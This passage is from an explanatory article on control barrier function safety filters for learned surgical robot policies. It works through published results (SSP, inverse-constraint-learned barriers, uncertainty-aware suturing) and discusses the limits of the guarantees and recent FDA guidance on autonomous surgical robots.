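The program may not even detect the risk. If it estimates the average from 200 simulated operations, there is an 82% chance that none of them includes a tear, in which case the estimate is 0.5 and λ falls.

### Correcting each command

A control barrier function b(x) is positive when the state x is safely inside the boundary, zero on the boundary and negative outside. To use one, engineers need a model of how the state changes, usually of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, give the standard condition, written here with a constant α:

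∇b(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α b(x) ≥ 0.

The first term is the rate at which b changes under the command u. The condition lets b fall quickly when the robot is far from the boundary, slowly when it is near, and not at all when it is on the boundary.

At each time step, a small optimisation finds the command closest to the one that the policy proposed:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to the condition above.

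If the proposed command already meets the condition, the filter does not change it. The condition is linear in u, so a computer can solve the problem in milliseconds.

Take a tool at distance d from a boundary, moving towards it at speed v. With b = d, the rate of change is −v, and the condition becomes

v ≤ αd.

Suppose the policy always commands 20 mm/s toward the boundary and α is 2 per second. The filter does nothing until the tool is 10 mm from the boundary. From there it limits the speed to twice the remaining distance per second, so the tool is 1.4 mm away after one second, 0.2 mm away after two, and in theory never reaches the boundary.

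A larger α lets the tool work close to the boundary at higher speed, but requires stronger brakes:

| α (per second) | Filter starts to slow the tool at | Strongest braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 mm | 40 mm/s² |
| 5 | 4 mm | 100 mm/s² |
| 20 | 1 mm | 400 mm/s² |

The tool in the earlier braking example could decelerate at only 100 mm/s². With α at 20, it would start to brake too late and cross the boundary at about 14 mm/s. A valid barrier function must therefore account for the robot's physical limits, so that some possible command always meets the condition.

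The filter also needs b to change gradually near the boundary, because the condition uses the slope of b. This makes an ordinary safe-or-unsafe classifier a poor barrier. Nakamura and colleagues found that classifiers in latent safety filters produce values that jump, and added a penalty on steep slopes to smooth them.

### A filter for surgical policies

Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, built such a filter for surgical robots. Their Safety-guaranteed Surgical Policy, published in March 2026, can correct any policy that outputs movements of the tool. They tried it with three:

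- **DEX**, a reinforcement learning method that uses demonstrations to guide its exploration.
- **A diffusion policy**, which learns by imitation and produces actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers.
- **A path follower**, which computes commands that bring the tool back to a given path.

For each task, a neural network learned the dynamics from 100 simulated demonstrations. The team then measured how far the network's predictions were from the robot's actual movements and used the largest errors to tighten the barrier condition. In the one-dimensional case, suppose the model can be wrong by 0.5 mm about the position and by 1 mm/s about the speed. The condition becomes

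v ≤ α (d − 0.5) − 1.

With α at 2, the tool now stops 1 mm before the boundary, which leaves room for both errors.

The filter enforces two barriers at once. The behavioural barrier keeps the robot near the demonstrations, where the learned dynamics should be accurate. Its formula is

b(s) = D² − ‖s − s_near‖²,

where s is the tool's position and orientation, s_near is the closest demonstrated state and D is the distance allowed. This is a form of support estimation. The spatial barrier keeps the tool out of a no-go zone. For a sphere with centre x_c and radius r, it is

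b(x) = ‖x − x_c‖² − r².

Only some of these parts come from data:

| Part | Source |
|---|---|
| Dynamics | Learned from demonstrations |
| Allowance for errors | Measured while the robot runs |
| Task policy | Learned for DEX and the diffusion policy; computed from a given path for the path follower |
| Centre of the behavioural region | The demonstrated states |
| Width of the behavioural region | Set by hand (D = 0.5) |
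| No-go zones | Set by hand |

A person has to specify where the no-go zones are, so the filter does not infer what surgeons were avoiding. The zones are closely related to the active constraints that bone surgery robots already enforce. Hu and colleagues plan to detect them from images.

The behavioural barrier also hardly restricts where the tool can go. If D is in metres, like the paper's other distances, it exceeds the 0.35-metre length of the straight path used in one test. A much tighter limit could conflict with the no-go zones. To get round a 40 mm-radius sphere centred on the demonstrated path, the tool has to move at least 40 mm away from that path, so if D were 30 mm, no route would satisfy both barriers.

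The simulated tests covered four tasks, such as picking up a needle or a piece of gauze, each with a spherical or cylindrical no-go zone in the way. Each policy made 60 runs in each of these eight settings. The table averages the results over the settings, and "safe success" means finishing the task without entering the zone:

| Policy | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Safe success without filter | Safe success with filter |
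|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEX | 69% | 0% | 24% | 77% |
| Diffusion policy | 87% | 7% | 10% | 41% |
| Path follower | 87% | 3% | 6% | 68% |

The filter greatly reduced collisions for every policy. With the filter, the diffusion policy still collided in up to 18% of runs in a single setting, and the path follower in up to 17%. Hu and colleagues prove that a robot that starts safe stays safe, but the proof assumes that the model's errors never exceed the measured bounds, which are only the largest errors observed so far. The proof also treats time as continuous, whereas a real controller updates its commands in steps.

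The robot sometimes avoided a collision but failed to finish the task. The diffusion policy picked up the needle in 99% of runs when there was no zone. With a zone and the filter, it succeeded safely in only 12%, and at most 5% ended in a collision. In most of the others, the robot neither collided nor finished. The filter corrects one command at a time and does not plan a route, so the robot can get stuck beside the zone if the policy keeps steering towards it.

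Hu and colleagues also varied the gain, α. Raising it from 5 to 25 roughly halved the average safety margin. They warn that a high gain can leave too little room to compensate for delays or errors in the model, as in the braking example.

The team then moved the DEX policy and the learned dynamics, without further training, to a da Vinci Research Kit, a laboratory version of the da Vinci surgical robot. With a no-go zone between the tool and its target, the tool entered the zone in all 10 trials without the filter and in none with it. This shows that the filter can work on real hardware, but zero entries in 10 trials is consistent with a true entry rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence.

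In a final test, the robot followed a cutting path on a mock lung with a tumour. The path crossed a sphere representing a region with important blood vessels, and the filter steered the tool around it and back to the path. In a patient, such a detour would protect the vessels but could leave part of the tumour behind. A surgeon would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

### Learning the barrier itself

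Yang and Sibai's method, published in October 2025, learns the boundary from demonstrations. It requires known dynamics and a reference controller that does the task but ignores safety. Starting with a constraint that allows everything, it repeats four steps:

1. Run the reference controller from random starting points and use the current constraint to label each state as safe or unsafe.
2. Train a neural network as a barrier function on these labels.
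3. Run the reference controller again, with the barrier as a filter.
4. Update the constraint so that it gives high scores to states visited by the filtered robot and low scores to those visited by the expert.

If the filtered robot takes a shortcut that the expert always avoided, the constraint's score rises along that path, and the next barrier blocks it. The constraint part is a variation of Kim's multi-task game. The barrier network has to be positive at safe states and negative at unsafe ones, and it has to satisfy the barrier condition along the safe stretches.

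Qadri and colleagues found that constraint inference recovers the backward reachable tube. This helps because a barrier function requires a set in which the robot can stay forever, and the states outside the tube form the largest such set.

Yang and Sibai tested the method on four simulated tasks, none of them surgical. To see how much the inferred labels mattered, they also trained barriers on the true labels:

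| Task | Collisions, inferred labels | Collisions, true labels | Success, inferred labels | Success, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, avoid an obstacle | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Pendulum, stay within limits | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car, avoid an obstacle | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor, avoid the ground | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

On the first three tasks, the inferred labels worked nearly as well as the true ones. On the quadrotor, they led to 11 times as many collisions as the true labels, so most of the collisions came from errors in the inferred boundary. Two earlier methods did far worse on this task, with collisions in 66% and 75% of runs. One treats actions the expert was unlikely to take as leading to unsafe states, and the other treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe.

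A shortcut in training caused part of the quadrotor's problem. To save time, Yang and Sibai trained the barrier only in the last round and chose safe commands from a coarse grid in earlier rounds. Training the barrier in every round took about 25% longer and lowered collisions to 9.3%.

The tests favoured the method because the simulated experts used the same reference controller as the learner, with a correct barrier added, and so departed from that controller only for safety. Surgeons depart from any simple controller for many other reasons, and Yang and Sibai acknowledge that the method would then forbid some safe states.

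The results also depend heavily on the threshold, the score above which a state counts as unsafe. Yang and Sibai suggest trying several thresholds and keeping the one that works best on validation data. In a simulator, engineers can choose a threshold by counting collisions with the true obstacle, but a hospital that does not know the true force limit cannot count how often a robot exceeds it.

### Handing control back to the surgeon

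A robot can also stop when its next movement is too uncertain. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (Empleo, Kim and colleagues, May 2025) combines this idea with a barrier filter. The team trained several diffusion policies on the same demonstrations of needle insertion. If the policies output similar movements, the robot carries out the average. If the outputs differ much more than they did in familiar situations, the system treats the situation as new and returns control to the surgeon.

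The roughly 100 training demonstrations came from a program that could read the needle's exact position in the simulator, and not from surgeons. The team then created situations that were missing from them:

- **Dropped needle.** The needle fell at step 8, and the system detected a problem at step 30.
- **Moved camera.** The policies disagreed strongly throughout when the camera had a poor view.
- **Moved tissue model.** Before insertion, the policies usually adjusted to the new position without raising an alarm. When the model moved after the needle was in, the disagreement rose sharply.

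A delay of 22 steps could matter if the robot keeps moving without its needle. Empleo and colleagues suggest the needle was mostly hidden from view, so the images barely changed when it fell. They ran each scenario several times and gave the detector the highest disagreement among the runs. In a real operation the robot has only one run, so it might detect a problem later or not at all. The alarm did not stop the robot in these experiments because the team wanted to see what it would do next.

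The barrier in this system is an ellipsoid, set by hand around the stitch, that keeps the needle tip from moving far enough to tear the wound. Empleo and colleagues could test it only on a recorded movement, because their simulator could not update the robot's speed more than once per second. That is too slow. In the one-dimensional example, the filter allows 20 mm/s at 10 mm from the boundary, and a tool that keeps this speed for one second ends up 10 mm past it. The da Vinci Research Kit can update the speed 100 times per second, so the tool would move only 0.2 mm before the next correction.

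### What the guarantee covers

A barrier filter guarantees that b(x) stays at or above zero if the robot starts inside the boundary, the dynamics are accurate enough and some possible command always meets the condition. This guarantee does not establish that the region inside the boundary is safe, and if the boundary is wrong, the filter still enforces it just as strictly.

If the learned limit is 4 newtons but a patient's tissue tears at 3.5, the filter will let the robot pull with 3.9 newtons for as long as the policy commands it. If the learned limit is too low, the filter will block a harder pull even when the surgeon needs one.

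Errors in measurement have the same effect. A robot that estimates force from stretch will pull with twice the permitted force if the tissue is twice as stiff as the value used in the estimate. An allowance for model error would help only if the measurements used to set it included stiff tissue. The surgical filter of Hu and colleagues could not express a force limit, because its state contains only the tool's position and orientation.

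A filter is still worth having when people are confident about the boundary, because it keeps the policy within that boundary even in untested situations. A wide no-go zone around a vessel that the robot can reliably locate is a good candidate. A filter that enforces a force limit inferred from a few dozen gentle operations can be no more trustworthy than that inference.

### Practice in late 2026

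SRT-H, the best-known learned surgical system, learned steps of gallbladder removal by imitating demonstrations. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and their colleagues described it in *Science Robotics* in 2025. Instructions in ordinary language specify the next subtask, and a learned policy carries it out. In its main test, SRT-H succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders, which were outside the body. This result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 31% at 95% confidence.

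Hu and colleagues include SRT-H among methods that often lack specific consideration of safety constraints. They are describing the whole group, so this does not show whether SRT-H has an explicit constraint. Imitation alone does not produce one, so the SRT-H results are evidence that a robot can learn the surgical steps, but not that it obeys a known limit.

Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026) describes a November presentation by Mathias Unberath, a Johns Hopkins computer scientist. His team builds a three-dimensional copy of an operating room, tries many variations in software and then tests a selected version on a physical robot in a mock room. In the demonstration, a humanoid robot had to clear away bottles and other objects after a procedure. Unberath also showed a robot performing part of a gallbladder operation on a live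 pig.

Unberath said that much of the safety evidence for a machine that follows a fixed plan concerns accuracy and repeatability. A system that chooses its own actions also needs tests across the anatomy, scenarios and rooms it may encounter. Simulated rooms can supply much of this variety, such as changes in lighting or blocked views. But they can't test a learned force limit unless the simulator already includes the force at which tissue tears, which nobody knows.

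American regulators are still deciding what evidence to ask for. In September 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a 50-page draft on what companies should submit for robotic surgical devices. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the draft covers motion control, delays, software, clinical data and training, among other subjects. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups want the agency to address questions about animal testing and evaluating simulations.

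The FDA held a workshop on robots with autonomous or remote-control functions on December 2 and 3. Its announcement, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), describes the workshop as an exchange of ideas to support the evaluation of benefits and risks, so it was for discussing evidence of safety rather than setting a standard for it. The agency has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*.

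An FDA official had been more specific in August, listing bench tests, animal and clinical studies, tests of precision and accuracy, algorithm validation, and tests of how people use the device (Agler, 2026, *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*). Adding autonomy can also move a device into a higher risk class, where the company must show that the device is safe and effective. One of Agler's examples of existing autonomy is a system that moves the camera to keep a surgical instrument in view, a much more modest task than pulling on tissue.

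Agler also warns that a machine may carry out an error before anyone can stop it, and that people who have less to do may lose track of the patient's condition. Both risks apply to a robot that hands control back when it is uncertain, because the surgeon has to take over at a difficult moment. Tests of such a robot should therefore include the surgeon. For a learned force limit, researchers could also pull tissue samples on a bench until they tear. This would provide evidence about higher forces, which recordings of safe surgery lack.
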